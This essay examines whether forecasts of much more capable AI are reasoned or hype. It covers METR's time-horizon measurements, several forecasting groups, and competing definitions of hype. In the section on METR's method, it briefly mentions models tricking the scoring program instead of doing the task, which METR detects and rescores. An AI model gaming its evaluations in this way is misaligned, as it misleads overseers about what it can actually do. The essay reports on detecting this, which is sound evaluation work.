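# Predictions of Much More Capable AI: Reasoned Forecast or Hype?

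## What is being predicted, and the argument for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that people need intelligence to do, such as answering questions, writing programs or proving theorems. Most of the systems now in the news are general-purpose models, which are very large neural networks that a company trains on text, images and code and then sells for many uses. These models have improved quickly since the early 2020s. Many researchers, companies and professional forecasters predict that they will soon be much more capable, and some expect them to outdo people at nearly all intellectual work within a few years. Critics call these predictions hype, meaning that they present the technology as more capable, or its future as more certain, than the evidence supports.

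The dispute grew sharper in November 2026. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, had sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Mother Jones, they concluded that Anthropic's AI development was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because the models themselves were helping. Soon afterwards Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI, would probably come in 2027 after all. A year earlier Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of such forecasts, had complained in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the economy "is being rebuilt at enormous expense around a myth".

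### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The newest at the start of December 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the leading models answered about 75% of these questions correctly in December 2024 and 85% by October 2025. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, so ten thousand chips running for a hundred days supply as much as twenty thousand of the same chips running for fifty.

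Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, so METR also measures a model's time horizon, which has no upper limit. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the best models in 2023 could manage software tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as fixing a simple bug. By the time Fox wrote, they could manage tasks of eight hours or more, such as building a complete software library.

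A quantity that doubles every *T* months (its doubling time) grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) in a year. *METR Time Horizons* applies this to two estimates of the trend. Doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and doubling every three and a half months means about ten times. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. People usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from one hour to two takes up as much room as the step from eight to sixteen, and exponential growth appears as a straight line.

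The forecast depends heavily on the slope, which is easy to overlook on such a chart. If a model with a horizon of eight hours improved for two years, doubling every seven months would bring its horizon to about 86 hours, or two working weeks, while doubling every three and a half months would bring it to about 930 hours, more than five months of full-time work.

### Four claims that go by one name

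Someone who says that AI is about to become much more capable may mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. AI will improve.
2. Within a few years AI will improve greatly on tasks that people can test.
3. AI will do most skilled work, or change the economy.
4. AI will match or surpass people by a given date.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI will improve, and a few higher scores are enough to support that claim. Predicting great improvement within a few years is a claim about speed, which two scores can't establish. The rise on GPQA Diamond from 75% to 85% could be part of a rapid increase that will continue or the last gain before scores reach the test's ceiling. The prediction needs support from a long series of measurements, on a scale that leaves room for much higher scores, and some reason to think the trend will continue.

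Even if the trend continues, it covers only tasks that someone can mark. Bengio and colleagues found the gains of 2025 striking in fields where answers are easy to verify, and they cautioned that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real applications. *Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 primer for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, quotes the book *AI Snake Oil* on this point: "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." A model that could do a lawyer's whole job would still not change the economy until firms used it. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that enormous inertia in the real world would delay any complete change of society.

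The dates forecast for these claims can be far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecast for one milestone is therefore a poor guide to the other. Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include economic deployment as well as capability. They also warn that a change of wording can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, so part of the 69-year gap may come from how the questions were worded.

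Forecasting a date also requires knowing where on the scale the milestone lies, so someone could know the trend exactly and still not know the year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project used the "automated coder" as their milestone, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They admitted that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite horizon does.

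Likewise, evidence against a bold claim doesn't necessarily count against a more modest one. If 2027 ends without a machine that surpasses people, that will count against those who predicted one by then, but it won't show whether test scores have stopped rising.

### Forecasts that have not yet come due

In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues, who write the International AI Safety Report with the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, judged that AI capabilities were more likely to continue improving than to plateau. They reasoned that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs, which suggested to them that developers had more clever techniques still to find. They gave no date for much more capable AI, and their argument supports continued improvement but provides little basis for estimating its speed.

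Most dated forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, set a high bar, requiring AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

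There are three reasons to be careful with these figures. First, panelists were predicting what the panel would come to agree on, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report after a reader pointed out an error involving a question of that kind, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Second, the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Third, the panel answered months before METR published its study of Anthropic.

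Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who takes part and scores them for accuracy, gives much earlier dates. Its median for the first "weakly general" AI system is 3 September 2027, with about 1,800 forecasters and a published range from September 2026 to November 2029. Its median for the first "general" AI system is 8 November 2030. According to the blog Forecasting AI Futures, the conditions for the general system include passing a very hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and having enough robotic skill to assemble a model Ferrari. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't require physical skill, yet Metaculus forecasters expect success about twenty years sooner. The extra requirement should make the Metaculus date later, so definitions don't easily explain the gap, and the two groups seem to disagree about AI itself. The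 Metaculus medians also change over time. The median for the weakly general system was June 2028 when the question had about 1,700 forecasters.

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a forecast of even faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how soon employers would use it.

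Their reasoning starts from METR's study, which they read as showing that AI's own help has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They had not seen this coming. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up by November 2026 a chance below 4%. They then extended several trends:

- Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work lead to a superhuman researcher in mid-2028.
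- The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation leads to late 2027.
- A straight line through the models' "research taste", their judgement about which experiments are worth running, leads to July or September 2027.
- The group's full model, restricted to those runs that match METR's estimate, has its median in February 2027.

The results are similar, but several rely on figures from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

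The same forecasters have also revised their dates considerably. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group reported little change in August, and the jump to 2027 came in November. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but revisions this large within a year suggest that the evidence constrains the date only loosely.

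Others who take the prospect seriously don't go this far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, now weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by an outside safety researcher, made that prediction precise enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal, but said the company may fail at it completely, HotNews.ro reported. A goal has no probability attached, so it is hard to count as a forecast. Marcus, at the skeptical end, wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald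 Trump's second term and probably not this decade.

### The argument

Behind the faster forecasts lies an argument with four premises:

1. Measured capability has risen fast and steadily.
2. Trends of this kind usually continue for a while.
3. The causes of this one are still at work.
4. Results on tests carry over to real tasks.

If AI capability has risen steadily, such trends tend to last, and the causes of this one persist, then scores on testable tasks will probably keep rising fast. Any conclusion about skilled work also requires that test results carry over to that work. Someone who rejects only this last assumption can still expect very high test scores in 2028. But anyone who thinks the causes are running out should doubt every prediction except the basic one that AI will improve.

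The main evidence for the fast rise is the time horizon. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the horizon at 50% success grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Whether the rise has been steady is more debatable. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, with a hint of faster growth from 2024 on, based on six data points. Later data confirmed the faster pace. The speedup supports predictions of rapid progress, but it also shows that the growth rate has changed once already and could change again.

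The premise that trends continue requires choosing which trend to continue. *METR Time Horizons* draws three lines through the same past data: doubling every seven months, doubling every three and a half months, and a fast period that slows to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The past data fit more than one of these lines, so choosing between them requires knowing what produces the growth.

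The most direct evidence here is METR's study of Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They attributed most of the present acceleration to AI doing research, and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. If they are right, AI contributes more to research as the models improve, which speeds up further improvement. The field calls this loop recursive self-improvement.

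The same researchers changed their view of the bottlenecks several times as they learned more, and they would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of only 1.3. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. But he stressed, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published richer data on its own research that same month and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The magazine added that the gains of recent years came with huge investments of money and computing power, which may not continue. So there is fairly good evidence that the causes are still at work, but it is much less clear whether they are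 getting stronger, since two leading companies give different answers.

The most pointed objection is that gains on tests may not carry over to work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. He finds the capabilities impressive but far below what the charts imply. The length of real task that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts required. He suspects a selection effect, because a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. Mowshowitz gives a smaller example. In *AI #195*, he reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had drawn level in November with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates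 from many benchmarks. Two weeks later he judged that the model had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways. That is one user's opinion, whereas Naam's figures come from inside the companies. His figures still show growth on real tasks, so they count against the early dates more than against progress itself.

How far to trust the people who make this argument also depends on their record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Metaculus forecasters once predicted weakly general AI for January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and they are still waiting for it.

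The other is financial interest. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, two weeks after METR published its study, and Marcus regards scenarios of imminent AGI as "practically marketing materials" for companies that need to raise money. Yet the AI Futures Project wants those companies to pause, and METR takes no money from them, though it depends on their permission to look inside. Someone with a financial interest can still be right, and anyone can check the premises where the data are public. Outsiders can't fully check METR's study, because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative.

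## What "hype" means and how it differs from a forecast

When Marcus likens scenarios of imminent AGI to marketing, he could mean that they go beyond the evidence, that the people behind them want money, or that the public has become too excited. People use "hype" for all three, and scholars haven't agreed on one meaning either. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) calls research on the subject productive but eclectic. A forecast is easier to define. It is a statement about the future that gives a date or period and a probability or range, and that can turn out wrong. A forecast can also be hype. "There is a 99% chance of AGI by next Christmas" is both if the speaker has no good grounds for the 99%.

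### Claim, motive or reaction

Several definitions treat hype as a fault in the claim itself. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines it as misrepresenting and inflating what AI systems can do. Her examples concern existing systems. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, said that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", and a 2018 New York Times article credited the game-playing program AlphaZero with insight and intuition. Placani distinguishes a factual error, attributing to a machine a human trait it lacks, from an inferential error, concluding without enough evidence that it has the trait. This distinction is useful for predictions because nobody can show before 2028 that a claim about 2028 is factually wrong, but the inference behind it can already be unsound.

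Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines hype as any claim about what an AI system is or can do that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical backing. She also wants such claims to be worded precisely. For instance, a high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't justify the claim that a model understands language.

Imprecise wording can also let a speaker imply more than they would defend. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) coins the term "glosslighting" for using a technical term that evokes its everyday meaning, then falling back on the narrow meaning when someone objects. One of its examples is a well-known paper about getting models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The paper left open whether the network was actually reasoning, but its title says the method elicits reasoning. LaCroix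 and colleagues call such ambiguity strategic even where nobody intends to deceive, because its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it. Their list of suspect terms includes "general intelligence", which matters for forecasts because a company could predict general intelligence, let the public imagine a human mind, and later point to test scores as proof.

Other writers look at the speaker's purpose. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. They call it a "lie of exaggeration". A lie requires the speaker to know that the promise is false, but the rest of their definition only requires it to be false.

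*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) goes further and treats hype as a deliberate way to secure money and influence and to achieve political ends. Ordinary hype, on this account, gathers around a product or breakthrough and soon fades. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some vague point in the future. Nobody can check that promise now, so investors can stay interested for years. AGI is the main example, because people disagree about what it is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would earn money. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that changes in AGI's predicted arrival date often reflect funding cycles and competition.

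This describes some talk about AGI well, but the link to funding cycles is an interpretation of public statements, and those statements are of very different kinds. In 2011, for example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. His estimate includes a probability and a date that is now close. Legg and others name different years, but that doesn't show that any of them is avoiding a test.

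Still others use the word for the public's reaction. In a University of Michigan policy brief, *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, Coyne (2026) places AI near a "peak of inflated expectations", where the gap between what people imagine and what the technology can do is widest. The phrase comes from the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations rise sharply, collapse and then settle. Coyne compares the present with the internet bubble of the late 1990s. But the internet kept spreading after share prices crashed, which suggests that the public's reaction is a poor guide to the technology. Knowing that expectations are at their peak also requires knowing how far the technology will go, which is the point in dispute.

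*Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann, 2022) defines hype as an inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of some science or technology, or of the evidence for them. Whether an exaggeration is inappropriate depends on what the audience needs and on whether the evidence is good enough, given the harm an error would do. For example, experts who review a grant application can discount the applicant's enthusiasm, but patients who read about a new treatment often can't. Intemann also distinguishes hype from fraud such as that of Theranos, which fabricated its claim to run many diagnostic tests on a single drop of blood. People can hype something without meaning to mislead anyone or saying anything strictly false.

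For judging predictions, the most sensible definition of hype is a claim that goes further than the evidence supports. Anyone can check for that without knowing the speaker's motives or waiting for a market to crash. The audience still matters, because a remark that experts take as a guess may sound like a promise to everyone else.

### Support without proof

Thais sets a very high standard for how much support a claim needs. For her, empirical support means that properly designed and reproducible research has demonstrated the capability, and that the capability holds outside the original experiment. Theoretical support means that the claim is "provably derived directly from statistical or mathematical theory".

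No prediction about AI in 2028 can meet either condition in 2026, because nobody can run an experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet or prove mathematically what companies will build. Thais still applies her idea of hype to the future when she calls the expectation of AGI in the near future perhaps the most widespread belief about AI that lacks a scientific basis. But if that expectation is hype merely because nobody has proved it, then so are the expectation that AGI is decades away, tomorrow's weather forecast, and an insurer's estimate of next year's car accidents. Intemann points out that all scientific reasoning goes beyond the evidence at hand and that people who have to make decisions want to know what is likely to happen, so going beyond the evidence can't by itself be the fault.

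Thais could reply that her definition covers only existing systems, which would fit most of its wording. The definition would then exclude forecasts, but it would also exclude the belief in near-term AGI that she wants to criticise. She could also say that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim, as she says of developers who want to deploy a system. That is a fair demand to make of someone who sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals, but it is less clear what it would require of a forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance by some date. That forecaster isn't asserting that AGI will arrive by then, and a critic who flatly denies that it will is making the stronger claim.

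A better reply starts from her own advice that AI researchers should estimate uncertainty, as other scientists do. Forecasters then need to support the probability they give, without having to prove that the event will happen. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain can show that it rained on about 70% of the earlier days with the same forecast, which is reproducible evidence about the method. On this reading, her definition allows good forecasts and still excludes a prediction of AGI that rests on one impressive test score.

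No forecaster has a record of correctly predicting AGI, because there is no agreed case of it. Forecasters have to build their record on nearer events, such as test scores, and then argue that their skill at predicting those carries over to AGI.

### Hard cases

By Blix and Glimmer's wording, a baseless prediction that comes true was never hype, because the tool did what the speaker promised. One of Intemann's examples suggests otherwise. In 2020 the presidents of the United States, France and Brazil, among others, promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 on the strength of small studies, the main two of which had fewer than forty patients each. People with lupus, who needed the drug, ran short of it, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments. If later trials had shown that hydroxychloroquine worked, those presidents would still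 have claimed more than they knew, and the shortages would still have happened. A baseless prediction about AI can likewise overstate what the speaker knows and cause harm, even if it comes true.

Failure alone doesn't make a prediction hype, because good forecasts sometimes fail too. If a forecaster correctly gives many events an 80% chance, about one in five won't happen. A failure still counts against a forecast, and it counts more when the forecaster was more confident. The probability of a miss is 20% if an 80% forecast was right, but only 1% if a 99% forecast was right.

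A sound forecast can also come from someone who is selling shares. The evidence for a claim is the same whether a chief executive or a disinterested professor makes it, so a motive alone doesn't make the claim hype. A motive does give listeners a reason to ask what the speaker left out. Intemann uses the term "implicit hype" for news stories about injections of platelet-rich plasma, a blood product that elite athletes use for injuries. Most of the stories never said that science had shown the injections to work, but they quoted delighted athletes and didn't mention several trials that had found no benefit. An AI company could do the same with correct numbers by publishing only the benchmarks on which its new model improved.

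Journalists can turn a forecast into hype without the forecaster's help. A headline in The Decoder said that Metaculus's community "predicts human-like AI by 2026". The forecast was a median date, which leaves an even chance of a later one, and it concerned "weakly general" AI. The headline omitted the uncertainty and exaggerated the claim. *The hype effect*, which reports an experiment on AI news with 622 Americans, defines hype as framing news through exaggeration or amplification.

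Experts sometimes share the blame for hype in the press. Intemann describes a 2016 Washington Post story about a stem-cell treatment for stroke. The trial had eighteen patients, six of whom suffered serious adverse effects, and it could test only whether the treatment was safe. The Post reported in its headline that researchers were "stunned" by an experiment that had helped a patient walk. The lead researcher warned against overselling the results, but he also told the newspaper about a 71-year-old in a wheelchair who was walking again. It is fairest to judge each version of a claim separately. If a newspaper shortens a forecaster's published range to a single year, the forecaster hasn't engaged in hype unless they then repeat that year themselves, for example on television.

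A confident prediction that AI will stall is harder to classify. Intemann reserves "hype" for optimistic exaggeration and calls the pessimistic kind "alarmism", but someone who says that progress is over is usually trying to reassure people. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) offers a better word, "underclaiming", which means implying that the best AI systems are less capable than they are. Researchers can do this by citing old failures. A 2017 study showed that small automatic additions to a text could fool systems that answer questions about it. Researchers were still citing the study years later as evidence about current systems, although by 2019 a newer model had raised the scores on its two tests from 39 to 69 and from 50 to 77. On a test of common-sense reasoning, the 2018 model BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later DeBERTa reached 96%. Yet Bowman sampled ten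 papers on the limits of language models from a 2021 conference and found that none examined a model released after the summer of 2019.

Those models are now obsolete, but the mistake is still easy to make because careful studies take time and new models keep arriving. Theoretical arguments can also lead people to underclaim. Two linguists had argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bowman accepts this for some definitions of "meaning", but points out that it can't be used to predict how well such a system will perform tasks that consist entirely of text. So a skeptic can't conclude that a system won't improve just because it doesn't understand language.

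A confident prediction that AI progress will stall has the same fault as hype, though few people would call it that. It presents the future as more certain than the evidence supports. Marcus partly avoids this problem when he says that AGI will not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, because that claim has a deadline and can be proven wrong.

### Whether the word misdirects criticism

Blix and Glimmer think that critics of AI pay too much attention to hype. They grant that there is plenty of it, that correcting false claims is important, and that most critics who use the word know about wider problems. They object that calling something hype raises the technical question of whether the tool works as advertised, when much of the harm doesn't depend on the answer.

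Their clearest example is a US government programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose opinions conflict with its foreign policy. The software will flag some people wrongly. But if officials want more deportations and want everyone else to keep quiet, these errors help them, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Even a perfectly accurate system would be a tool for punishing speech. Likewise, someone who floods public debate with AI-made propaganda doesn't need the software to work as well as its sellers claim.

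Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have described claims about automation as advertising. Blix and Glimmer agree, but add that only investors and employers are the customers, and that to workers the same claims are a threat. An employer can hold down pay by pointing to a possible replacement, even one that does worse work. Cheap AI services may also take over a market from the low end, as fast fashion did.

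The visa example is convincing because it describes a harm that would remain even if every claim about the software were true. The argument about wages is weaker because it itself relies on forecasts that employers and customers will accept lower quality for a lower price, and that wages will fall as a result. Blix and Glimmer see no reason to expect AI to spread differently from cheap clothes and furniture. But a mistake in a contract or a diagnosis can do far more harm than a broken shelf, so how far the comparison holds depends on how good the software becomes, which a union preparing for negotiations would want to know.

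Bowman adds a practical reason to describe capability accurately. If researchers tell a company that its system doesn't work when its managers can see that it does, the managers will be less inclined to believe those researchers about the harm it causes.

### Telling a reasoned forecast from hype

Coyne advises public bodies that are thinking of buying an AI tool to ask what the seller claims, how convincing the evidence is, which metric would show that the tool works and whether anyone independent has evaluated it. She warns that companies' claims about their present products are often really claims about future ones. A buyer can try out a present product before paying for it. Nobody can try out a model from 2028, so a prediction calls for other questions:

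1. Does it give a date and a measure?
2. Does it state a probability or a range?
3. Can outsiders inspect the reasons?
4. Is the claim no stronger than its evidence?
5. Does the forecaster revise it after an error?

Intemann thinks that hype comes in degrees, and a prediction can likewise do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

Belsunces Gonçalves cites Altman's remark in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. This date is vague, since two thousand days is about five and a half years and five thousand is nearly fourteen. A forecast also needs a way to measure whether the prediction has come true, and the measure has to fit the claim. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits. Profits can be checked, but they are a better measure of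 commercial success than of intelligence.

A stated probability lets different people draw different conclusions from the same forecast. Intemann argues that how much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt found that BPA, a chemical in plastic, was damaging the eggs of her laboratory mice, and she later warned the public. Manufacturers called her an alarmist. There was little evidence about BPA's effects on people, but baby bottles contained it, and Intemann thinks the possible harm to infants could justify an early warning.

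Likewise, a 10% chance that AI will take over most office work by 2028 may be enough reason for a government to prepare but not for a student to give up an accounting degree. A forecaster who says "10%" lets them decide, while one who says "it could happen" or "it won't happen" has partly decided for them. A single probability is hard to check, however. The AI Futures Project's wide range for the automation of white-collar work is compatible with either outcome, so only a longer series of forecasts can show whether the group's numbers are reliable.

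If the reasons are public, a critic can reject one step and keep the rest. Someone who doubts that researchers can measure a model's "research taste" can drop that part of the AI Futures Project's argument and see what the other extrapolations imply. METR's study of Anthropic is harder to criticize this way because it contains redacted evidence.

The fourth question can identify hype that uses only real data. If the data fit both the slower and the faster growth rate for time horizons, they support a range of results. A speaker who mentions only the result of the faster rate has exaggerated, even though the calculation is correct. Someone who predicts mass unemployment from either rate alone is making a claim about employers, and time horizons provide no evidence for it.

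Revision is harder to judge, because a forecaster who learns from mistakes and a promoter who keeps postponing a promise both change their dates. Probability theory offers some help. Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and thinks that next year's evidence is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. If encouraging evidence would raise the estimate to 60%, discouraging evidence has to lower it to 20%, so that the average stays at 40%:

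0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

Forecasters who expect to raise their estimate of the chance that an event will happen by a given year should raise it now. Revisions to that estimate should therefore be hard to predict, and a long run of them in one direction suggests that the forecaster has been ignoring something. Median dates are a little different, because they tend to drift later as time passes without the event happening. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, whereas a promoter who was only postponing a promise would have had no reason to move the date earlier.

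## How AI capability is measured and how fast it has risen

The case for the faster forecasts starts from the premise that measured capability has risen fast and steadily. Checking this requires a way to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2026, and ordinary benchmarks are bad at that. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a very weak model gets about 25% by guessing, and a very strong one gets 100%, or a little less if the answer key has mistakes. Scores are informative only between those limits, and models now pass through that range quickly. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too high for their scores to show which is better.

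This happened to the common-sense test that Bowman cites. Once DeBERTa had scored 96%, later models could gain four points at most. Ho and colleagues expect OpenAI's o1 and o3 both to answer nearly every question correctly on WinoGrande, another test of everyday reasoning, although o3 is clearly the stronger model. The same thing is happening to GPQA Diamond, where gains in 2025 alone took up two-fifths of the remaining room for improvement.

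METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are the two main ways around this problem.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. METR thought this made sense because AI agents, which are models that use tools and act in many steps, seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the group's method for turning this pattern into a number.

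METR starts by collecting tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complicated system is a better example of a long task, since each repair may reveal a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

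METR then pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

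Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this setup on a small, separate set of tasks, and gives the model six attempts at each task in the main set. METR uses programs and human reviewers to look for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescores those attempts.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. One way to write it is:

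P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task for a person, P(*t*) is the model's chance of completing it, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P(*t*) is one half. Written with logarithms, the same curve is P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(ln *h* − ln *t*))), so the chance of success depends on the ratio of *t* to *h*, not on the difference in minutes.

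The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two horizons for that model on METR's original set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. To find *b*, put both into the formula:

0.8 = 1 / (1 + (27/289)^*b*), so (27/289)^*b* = 0.25 and *b* = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

This curve gives Opus 4.5 a 72% chance of success on a one-hour task, 63% on a two-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 33% on a sixteen-hour task. Doubling the task length lowers the chance of success by only nine or ten percentage points, so raising it from 50% to 80% requires halving the length more than three times, which is why the 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon. If success fell off twice as steeply, with the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 88 minutes.

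A model with a two-hour time horizon can still fail at shorter tasks, and its success rate varies from one two-hour task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon on the original task set was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

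Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar, because the main problem with these systems has been reliability. He is right that the bar makes a big difference. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, though that is too far from the data to be reliable. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter bar lowers every model's horizon without changing the trend much. But individual models can differ. The Decoder noted that when Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

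### How fast time horizons have grown

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite, the set of tasks it uses for every model. It gave new estimates for 14 models in its announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026). Four of those estimates are below, followed by a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
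|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values for the first four models differ somewhat.

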